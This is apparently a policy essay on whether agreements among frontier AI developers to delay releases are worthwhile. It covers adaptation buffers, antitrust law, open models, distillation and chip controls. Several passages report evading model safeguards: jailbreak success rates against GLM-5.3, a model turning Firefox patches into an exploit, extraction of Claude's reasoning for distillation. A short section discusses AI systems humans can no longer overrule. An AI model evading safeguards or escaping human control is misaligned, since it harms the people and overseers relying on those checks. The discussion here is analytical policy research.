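### A period of warning

Toner's answer is the adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. To prepare for hacking, they could train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models into widely used defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Much of this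 work doesn't involve AI. Toner offers these lists as sketches and says she is not an expert in either field.

Most of these measures would still be useful after an open model arrived, so her argument relies mainly on preparation that lasts. The basic formula, which multiplies the extra monthly harm by the shorter of the delay and the lead, leaves out such preparation.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the capability's spread through limited, targeted restrictions. She values the present arrangement, in which companies keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, because in her account the buffer begins with a clear forecast, which can come before any model has the capability. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, that its models were "on the cusp"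 of helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

In the running example, an unguarded model causes 5 units of harm a month and the lead is four months. Suppose a protective program takes six months to build and cuts that harm by 20 percent, or 1 unit a month. Defenders would build it anyway, but only once they see the need. If they start when the open model appears, the world is without the protection for six months. If they start when the closed model appears, that falls to two months, which prevents 4 units of harm. The basic formula gives the same benefit for withholding the closed model throughout the lead. If a forecast lets defenders start two months earlier still, they finish just as the open model arrives and prevent another 2 units, without making the public wait longer for the closed model.

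Forecasts matter most where defenses are slow to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks' lead may have been all software companies needed to prepare for Claude Mythos. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance take far longer, and the paper argues that the United States cannot wait for the models that make these defenses necessary before building them. If a biological defense takes five years to build, a four-month head start still leaves 56 months of exposure. An agreement limited to the lead can help at the end of such a program but cannot replace an early start.

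Leicht and Phillips-Robins add a political reason to prepare. Officials surprised by a dangerous model, with no standards or defenses ready, may see no choice but to ban it or accept it. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary process for companies to share models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of the month.

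### How much of this depends on an agreement

The adaptation buffer exists because open models lag behind closed ones, whether or not the closed companies have an agreement. If its safeguards hold, a closed company can release its model to everyone on the first day and attackers will still have to wait for an unguarded version. In the example, no one has to withhold a model to get the 4 units from an early start.

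How much withholding a model adds depends on how well its safeguards work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested simple ways around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and of Anthropic's Claude models. The methods worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude. Fasano and colleagues published the comparison for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and more determined attackers might do better against Claude. But if the safeguards are as good as these tests suggest, a general release leaves most of the buffer in place.

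Withholding a model protects against the failure of its safeguards, gives chosen defenders a head start, and may delay open developers who rely on distillation. Someone can therefore accept all of Toner's argument and still think that the drawbacks of a long delay in public release outweigh the benefits.

### The distance between attackers and defenders

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) judge restrictions by differential access, their 2025 term for a strategy of shaping access to AI's hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They measure success by the gap between the two groups. Keeping a model from everyone may leave that gap unchanged, or even shift it in the attackers' favor if they find substitutes first.

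Differential access therefore relies on differences in when groups get a capability and whether they can use it, which the formula's single lead leaves out. Under this policy, developers manage access to keep a capability from attackers, while companies and governments promote its use among defenders by providing money, staff and tools as well as access.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare managed access to quarantine, which delays infections but cures nobody. China kept Covid-19 largely outside its borders for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and few of its vulnerable elderly took them. When the restrictions ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed. Managed access could likewise hide a problem instead of solving it if nobody uses the delay to prepare. Only the basic product would then remain in the calculation, and the full harm would begin when the open model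 arrived. Ee and Kraprayoon expect it to arrive even if every frontier developer agrees to restrict access, because open models would keep improving. In June 2026 they estimated that open models were about eight months behind.

They propose using the time for a program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Governments would decide which defenders to help first, starting with services such as water and electricity and with software that many sectors share. Developers, security companies and operators would then turn general models into tools that a water utility can run, testing them on simulated copies of its control systems. Engineers would work on site with organizations that could not install the tools alone. UPGRADE, an American health research program, already spends more than $40 million on tools that find and patch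 flaws in hospital systems.

Without such help, the benefits may go mainly to organizations that are already well protected. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected defenders access to Mythos, began mostly with large American firms. CEPS is optimistic about the six-month window but has reservations about who counts as a defender. Ee and Kraprayoon also acknowledge that buffers can delay useful and even lifesaving products, and make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about a model they can't use.

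### Adapting to what has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of what the time is for. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while holding fixed how capable AI is and how widely it has spread. Climate policy has the same distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defenses. The OECD estimated that 27 percent of climate finance went to adaptation.

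Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restraint in releasing models acts on the second step, while adaptation acts on the last three through avoidance, defense and remedy. For example, if terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance could mean detecting intrusions and prosecuting those responsible across borders. Defense could mean finding and patching the grid's security holes before the attack, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

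These measures reduce the harm that remains after the lead ends, which the formula does not count. They also protect against attackers the lead never held back. A backup generator makes a hospital safer both from a criminal using a downloaded model and from an intelligence service with its own.

Adaptation can also change whether an open release is acceptable. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can fall above or below the threshold of unacceptable risk, depending on how resilient society is when the weights are released. A few months could therefore make a release tolerable if important protections are completed in that time. They also believe that open models can strengthen resilience in ways closed ones cannot. If so, some adaptation will start only when the buffer ends.

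### When the buffer is too short

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time to do this. But the cycle can take much longer than any lead. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

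Toner also warns that adaptations may be too slow or too hard, and security work in 2026 supports the warning. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Mythos and other new models found more flaws, and found them faster, but that repairs did not keep up. Developers have to test each patch in case it breaks something else, and users have to install it. Attackers can also use a published patch to learn where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could steal files and passwords from anyone who visited a malicious page. The buffer protects users only when fixes reach them, so counting the flaws defenders have found overstates the protection.

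Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Some weeks after its weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open from the start. Then came a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his judgment, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expects an expensive period of adjustment, not a collapse.

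The lack of a catastrophe in those months does not show whether the buffer was worth having. Defenders may have fixed the worst flaws in time, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared in April. To help distinguish these explanations, it would be useful to count the flaws that GLM-5.3 could have exploited if defenders had not used Mythos to fix them first.

A buffer can also end without a new release. Toner mentions that someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Nobody can recall those models, and defenders might have no warning.

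She is most pessimistic about several new threats arriving within a few years, especially alongside economic or geopolitical turmoil. The same officials and engineers would have to deal with all of them. Suppose a new danger appears every six months and each takes the same team eight months to prepare for. The team is ready for the first danger eight months after it appears, but for the fourth only 14 months after it appears. The backlog keeps growing, so no fixed lead is long enough. Faster preparation, more people or a slower arrival of new capabilities would each help more than another month or two of delay.

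For some capabilities, more time may not produce a defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to protect against weaker ones that have spread, but they warn that in fields such as biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models. They think governments may then have to restrict the capability itself, which Toner expects to become steadily harder.

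### Loss of control

Toner excludes the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. Societies have long experience of adapting when new technology gives criminals stronger tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than people.

Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples, but they mean a gradual process in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Their suggestions include limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval of important decisions, and the removal of AI systems that decide badly. These remedies work only if people can still overrule the systems, so they do not address Toner's worry about systems that people can no longer overrule.

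A few months' delay gives little protection against a model that nobody can control. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if a leading developer recognizes the danger and does not deploy the model, falling costs will let others build one like it. Defenders would also struggle to use such a model safely. The delay could still help if researchers used it to learn how to control these models, but that is a reason to do alignment research rather than to patch software or stockpile masks.

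Anthropic has promised to delay while it is ahead. Anyone who defends that promise as protection against losing control of AI therefore needs a different argument from Toner's.

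## The case that such agreements are empty

A lead-only agreement can do very little good even if every signer keeps its word. Open models may already allow most of the harm, or the lead may be too short to make an agreement worthwhile. Less careful developers may gain from the signers' delay, and the effort spent on the agreement might do more good elsewhere. Only some of these objections depend on the lead being short.

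### The floor that open models set

Someone determined to misuse AI can use the best open model today, whatever closed developers agree to. Suppose the open models already in circulation cause 4 units of harm a month. In the running example, a guarded release of the new closed model adds 1 unit, for a total of 5, and an unguarded open equivalent will later add 5, for a total of 9. A perfect agreement keeps the total at 4 instead of 5 while the lead lasts, but it cannot bring the total below 4 or prevent the rise to 9.

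This floor exists however long the lead is, but it doesn't make every agreement empty. Holding the total at 4 instead of 5 for three years would spare the world 36 units, while doing so for a week would spare almost nothing. An agreement is empty only if the lead is close to zero or the closed model adds almost nothing to what open ones can do.

Even when the average lead is short, open developers copy some skills much more slowly than others. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* compared open and closed models on several kinds of work. The open model Kimi K3 entered a public ranking for website code in first place, and on a test of work in a computer terminal it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for the closed model Sol. But on professional knowledge work, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about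 63 percent of direct comparisons. The gap was wider still when models had to find several facts scattered through a very long text. The closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent on that task, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent.

The developers ran most of the K3 tests themselves, and none of these tests measures harm. The average lead is also a poor guide to the lead in any one dangerous capability. Barry's estimate of the lead in hacking is about twice Raschka's estimate for general tests. An agreement covering only capabilities that are slow to copy could therefore be worthwhile even if the average lead were near zero.

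Another reply is that closed services reach many people who would never set up an open model. The floor describes what a determined person can do, and many people who might misuse a chatbot are not determined. This reply has weakened, at least for people who can write software. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were open-weight. A survey by Mozilla and SlashData found that 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Neither figure covers the general public, who mostly use AI through apps. But anyone who can rent an open model from a hosting company doesn't need to buy chips, and if one host bans a user, another may not.

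### The break-even lead

An agreement costs something before it delays anything. Companies have to negotiate it, arrange checks on one another and pay for legal advice. Call these fixed costs F. Other costs grow with each month of delay: the companies' lost revenue and b, the benefits that the public, including defenders without managed access, goes without. If the delay lasts exactly as long as the lead,

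net gain = (m − b) × L − F

The break-even lead, L*, is the lead at which this gain is zero:

L* = F / (m − b)

If m is 1, b is 0.5 and F is 1.5 units, the break-even lead is three months. A four-month lead gives a net gain of 0.5 units, and a two-month lead gives a net loss of 0.5 units. Raschka's 93 days would be barely above break-even. These inputs are illustrative, but under the formula a shrinking lead can make an agreement worthless well before the lead reaches zero.

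A delay of fixed length needs a longer lead, because the companies give up benefits for the whole delay even if their lead ends early. Suppose they promise to wait six months whatever happens. They then give up 3 units of benefits even if an open model arrives in month two. Adding F brings the total to 4.5 units, so the lead has to last four and a half months to make up for it. Companies can avoid this by agreeing to end the delay when a comparable open model appears.

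A standing rule lowers the break-even lead by spreading the cost of negotiation. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months and the rule lasts two years, the companies negotiate once and delay four times. The break-even lead falls to

1.5 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.75 months

If each round also requires 0.25 units of fresh checking, the figure rises to 1.25 months. Fixed overhead is therefore a serious objection to a single delay when the lead is two or three months, but a much weaker objection to a lasting rule until the lead shrinks to a few weeks.

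The companies may need a longer lead than the public does before an agreement is worthwhile to them, because they lose the revenue while most of the benefit goes to other people. The sums are large, with roughly 40 percent of the stock market tied to expectations about AI in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies could therefore decline to sign an agreement that would be good for the public.

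Companies can avoid much of F by making parallel promises, in which each announces its own delay without a pact. They don't have to negotiate terms or pay a common inspector, and they face less legal risk, which in the United States may be the largest saving. But any company can drop its promise when it likes, and its rivals may find out late.

### What competition law adds to the cost

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products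 has the same form.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a pause meant to prevent catastrophe. But to find out, a company would have to risk triple damages and years of litigation, including class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement policy.

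The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test, and other developers working on similar models then pause too. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is low, because Section 1 requires an agreement. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal pact carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make it work would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

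On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs say the companies made this agreement in public. Their complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It presents Amodei's September essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance.

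Amodei wrote that some safety talks between competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They complain that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, as CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

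These are allegations, and the reported talks go beyond parallel promises. But the case shows that companies can be sued without having signed anything. If legal work adds 1 unit to F in the example, the break-even lead for a single delay rises from three months to five. Damages would also cost the companies money, though most of that would be a transfer to customers rather than a loss to society.

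#### Proposed exemptions and guidance

Lawyers had warned about this problem well before the lawsuit. In November 2025, Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argued that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. According to an article in Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Small firms may find cooperation even harder because they have fewer resources for legal review.

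In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would cover sharing information to coordinate strategies, including delay, for reducing certain AI security risks. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks followed in July with the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A one-page summary from Schiff's office (2026) lists theft, distillation and weaponization of American models by adversaries among the risks the bill covers. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing markets would stay illegal.

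According to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, the Senate bill would let companies agree to delay or limit AI. That could protect a lead-only agreement, but only if it aimed at a covered risk. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit said that Congress had enacted no exemption.

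In September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks.

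Guidance has more support than an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. In November, most of the antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but said they would welcome guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One panelist recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

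In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than one would expect from the argument over a waiver. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution for an actual pause. If the law required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have this advantage over a private pact of the same length.

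#### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, and expressly mentions those that limit production or technical development. An agreement can escape the ban if it brings progress whose benefits consumers share, if its restrictions are indispensable, and if it leaves real competition in place. A pact that covered every closed developer at the frontier might not meet the last condition.

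In 2004 the EU stopped letting companies ask the European Commission for an individual exemption in advance, so they have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the Commission has since offered one soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors, but it covers sustainability, not AI safety.

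*Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission's president said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down. The same month, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that Europe's top competition official was less welcoming. A company that sells in both the US and Europe would have to satisfy European law even if Congress passed an antitrust exemption.

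### Whether restraint favors careless developers

When a careful company holds back, its customers may go to a less careful one. Anthropic gave a version of this reason for dropping its earlier promise to pause, and Axios found American companies and officials worried that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, called for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. In Felstead's view, no company could be confident that the others would pause too.

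Customers can switch providers quickly. Google had the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it in August 2026. A popular open model also becomes the base for other people's work. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A company that returns after a long delay may not win all of these users back.

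How much a company loses by delaying a release depends on how long the delay is relative to its lead. If it is 93 days ahead of the best open model and holds back a release for 60 days, it still releases 33 days ahead. It gives up sales, and may lose customers who prefer a cheaper open model that is nearly as good, but no open developer overtakes it. When the competitors are open developers, the argument is strongest if the lead is near zero or shorter than the delay. When the competitor is a closed company outside the agreement, the argument holds however long the lead over open models is, because that company may be only a month behind.

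A post on X, written from Anthropic's side and archived by The Code, describes the version of pacing that Anthropic prefers, in which only the very best models would slow down. Its author accepts that this would hurt the leading companies' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers, and offers this as evidence that Anthropic is not trying to shut out competitors. Someone who thinks the challengers are less careful would see helping them as a drawback.

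The administration's "moat-digging" charge reflects the opposite fear, that coordination would entrench the leaders. The design of the agreement determines which fear is justified. Outsiders are free to catch up if an agreement binds only its members, but a rule that also burdens newcomers protects the leaders.

Developers that trail the leaders are also not necessarily careless. Some of Z.AI's staff, for example, helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. If the developers who gain ground take as much care as the leaders, the shift in influence may cost the leaders money without making anyone less safe. This argument is weaker for downloadable models, whose safeguards any user can remove, than for hosted ones.

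### Resilience instead of delay

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, ahead of attempts to keep dangerous models out of circulation. They think such attempts can delay the spread of these models by at most a few months, because rivals know the basic techniques and can match the best models quickly. They also consider the approach brittle. If everything depends on one defense, a single discovery that makes training cheaper could break it, and the damage will be worse if no other defenses are in place.

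Their main precedent is computer security. On the early internet, worms could spread across the world and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders succeeded by rewarding people who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and testing software automatically, without restricting access to computers. Some of the testing tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, including attackers, but became mainly defensive, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

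The commentary in AI Frontiers defends open models on similar grounds. Banks can block suspicious transactions, security companies can fix flaws, and fertilizer sellers can control the ingredients of explosives, even when the attacker uses an open model. The commentary also argues that restrictions need solid evidence of harm, and that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That judgment dates from August 2025, before Mythos.

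Resilience has value at any length of lead, but a long lead makes delay a stronger competitor. In the running example, four months of delay bring 2 units of benefit, after subtracting what the public loses but before subtracting F. If the companies and officials spent the same effort on defenses instead, they would do equally well by cutting the harm from an unguarded open model by 1.7 percent over two years:

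0.017 × 5 × 24 ≈ 2 units

With a 12-month lead, the delay would bring 6 units, and the defenses would have to cut the harm by 5 percent to match it.

Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case applies less well to a voluntary agreement, because they object to governments restricting companies on the basis of predicted harm, especially when officials bypass the normal legislative process. An agreement among companies does not by itself restrict anyone else. But since it fails when an open model catches up, its supporters may next ask governments to restrict open models too. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who propose such controls to specify where they would stop.

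Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that good evaluations before release could give defenders more time. The disagreement is mostly about whether delay takes effort away from resilience. They admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government has been bad at providing these. A few companies can delay a release without any of that, and the revenue they give up would not have gone to hospitals or water utilities anyway. The case for choosing resilience over delay is therefore strongest where the same officials and security engineers would have to do both jobs.

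## The case for lengthening the lead

If open models trail closed ones by four months, closed developers can try to use those months well, or they and their governments can try to extend the lead to eight. Anthropic wants governments to try to extend it. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and estimates that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to stop Chinese laboratories from smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

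This is one country's lead over another. It matches the lead over open-weight models only while the best open models are Chinese and their developers keep publishing them. While both are true, each month added to the lead allows a long enough delay to prevent one more unit of harm in the running example, and gives defenders another month to work.

### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

The argument became public after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered acting against open models, possibly by sanctioning Chinese laboratories. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not.

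Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. Most of his case has little to do with open weights, because his main fear is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build stronger models than America's. He thinks the most dangerous of these may be one trained in secret for the army. Open weights matter more to his second fear, that people will misuse powerful models or that the models will have serious alignment problems. But he saw no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

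Anthropic also proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, that it deter industrial-scale distillation, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be required to undergo safety tests before release. The first two would slow the developers that publish the strongest open models. Testing would not slow a model that passes, but it could keep dangerous weights from being published wherever the tester has the power to stop a release. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

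Anthropic and the companies behind the letter agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with distillation. He disagreed about safety. The companies claimed in the letter that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense takes years to develop.

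David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. The company does have an interest in a longer lead, since customers would have to pay for the best models for longer. The signatories have interests too. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that many of them profit when models become cheap, because customers use models alongside the signatories' products. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies run models themselves. Neither side's motives are evidence of how much any measure would lengthen the lead.

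Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Congress was considering narrower measures. One House bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's draft defense bill had a similar rule for the Defense Department. Chinese developers may lose some American customers under such rules, but the rules do little to slow the training of the next model, so they barely change the lead.

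### How much of the followers' speed comes from distillation

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to possible next words. Companies that host models do not reveal those probabilities. Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that followers therefore train on text. They send a stronger model many questions, filter its answers, and train their own model to predict the answers that remain. They can also have the stronger model clean up existing data or grade their own model's answers.

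A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's step-by-step reasoning than from its final answers alone. In an experiment for *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on reasoning from three commercial models. Before this training, the model scored under 1 percent on a test of school arithmetic. It scored 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the reasoning. The reasoning helped much less on harder mathematics, where the model scored 12 to 16 percent with it and 11 percent with answers alone. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a great deal this way, but a large laboratory starts with a much better model and wants to teach it much harder skills.

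Followers do put effort into training on leaders' outputs. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for an earlier batch, they contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used 20 billion tokens of comparable training data. Lambert warns that quantity is a crude measure, because a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse.

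American security agencies think the effect is large. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and says it makes their development timelines "significantly shorter", but does not say by how many months. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, long after R1 came out.

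*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that people have oversold the effect. The largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, a teacher's answers help mainly at the start. DeepSeek showed with R1 that a model can learn to reason even without them. Chinese companies could also pay experts at home to write training data, as American companies do. But the essay concedes that human experts cost far more and that training without a teacher's answers is less efficient, so losing access to American models would still set followers back somewhat.

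In February 2026, Lambert attributed much of open models' ability to keep up to constant distillation, but thought distillation mattered less as reinforcement learning grew (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*, 2026). Later that month, he doubted that it was crucial to Chinese laboratories' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect as a gap in time.

Chinese developers also learn from one another. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people describe a division of labor in which DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap with further training. If they are right, followers could still have their main shortcut even if they could no longer learn from any American model.

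#### What happened when companies tightened their defenses

The most direct evidence comes from autumn 2026, after Anthropic had started showing users summaries of Claude's reasoning and blocking a common trick for extracting the original. According to Zhou, the company said its measures had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, while wrongly flagging fewer than one in a thousand cases.

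In November, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that stronger safeguards had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but was aiming for the end of the year instead, partly because of the safeguards. This suggests that cutting off outputs can delay a model by a month or so. But the sources were anonymous, and they did not say how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

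Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to a Reuters finding relayed in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A follower can learn from whichever strong model is easiest to reach, so how well the defenses work depends largely on the least protected company near the frontier. The security agencies recommend that companies share intelligence about distillation campaigns, and Anthropic has asked its American rivals to adopt similar defenses.

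Nobody has an agreed estimate of how many months distillation saves, and a plausible range of assumptions gives very different answers. Suppose distillation supplies a fraction k of a follower's speed, and closed companies could stop it completely. A four-month lead would become

4 / (1 − k) months

If k is 10 percent, the lead grows to about four and a half months, which would hardly change the value of an agreement. At 50 percent, the lead doubles to eight months, and the harm avoided by a long delay could double too.

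It is also unclear whether a follower that relies on distillation can overtake its teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to how well Sonnet had learned from Opus.

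### What chip controls add

Lambert expects restrictions on chips to matter far more than restrictions on distillation. A company can get around a ban on using a model much more easily than it can smuggle and install tens of thousands of processors. In its May paper, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

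In the model by Pilz and colleagues, each doubling of the leader's resources adds about six and a half months to its lead. An 11-fold advantage is nearly three and a half doublings, or a lead of almost two years, which is close to the top of Anthropic's range. This estimate is rough because national totals overstate the gap between two particular models. A country with a small share of the world's chips can still put many of them into one training run, and its laboratories can build on published weights and methods.

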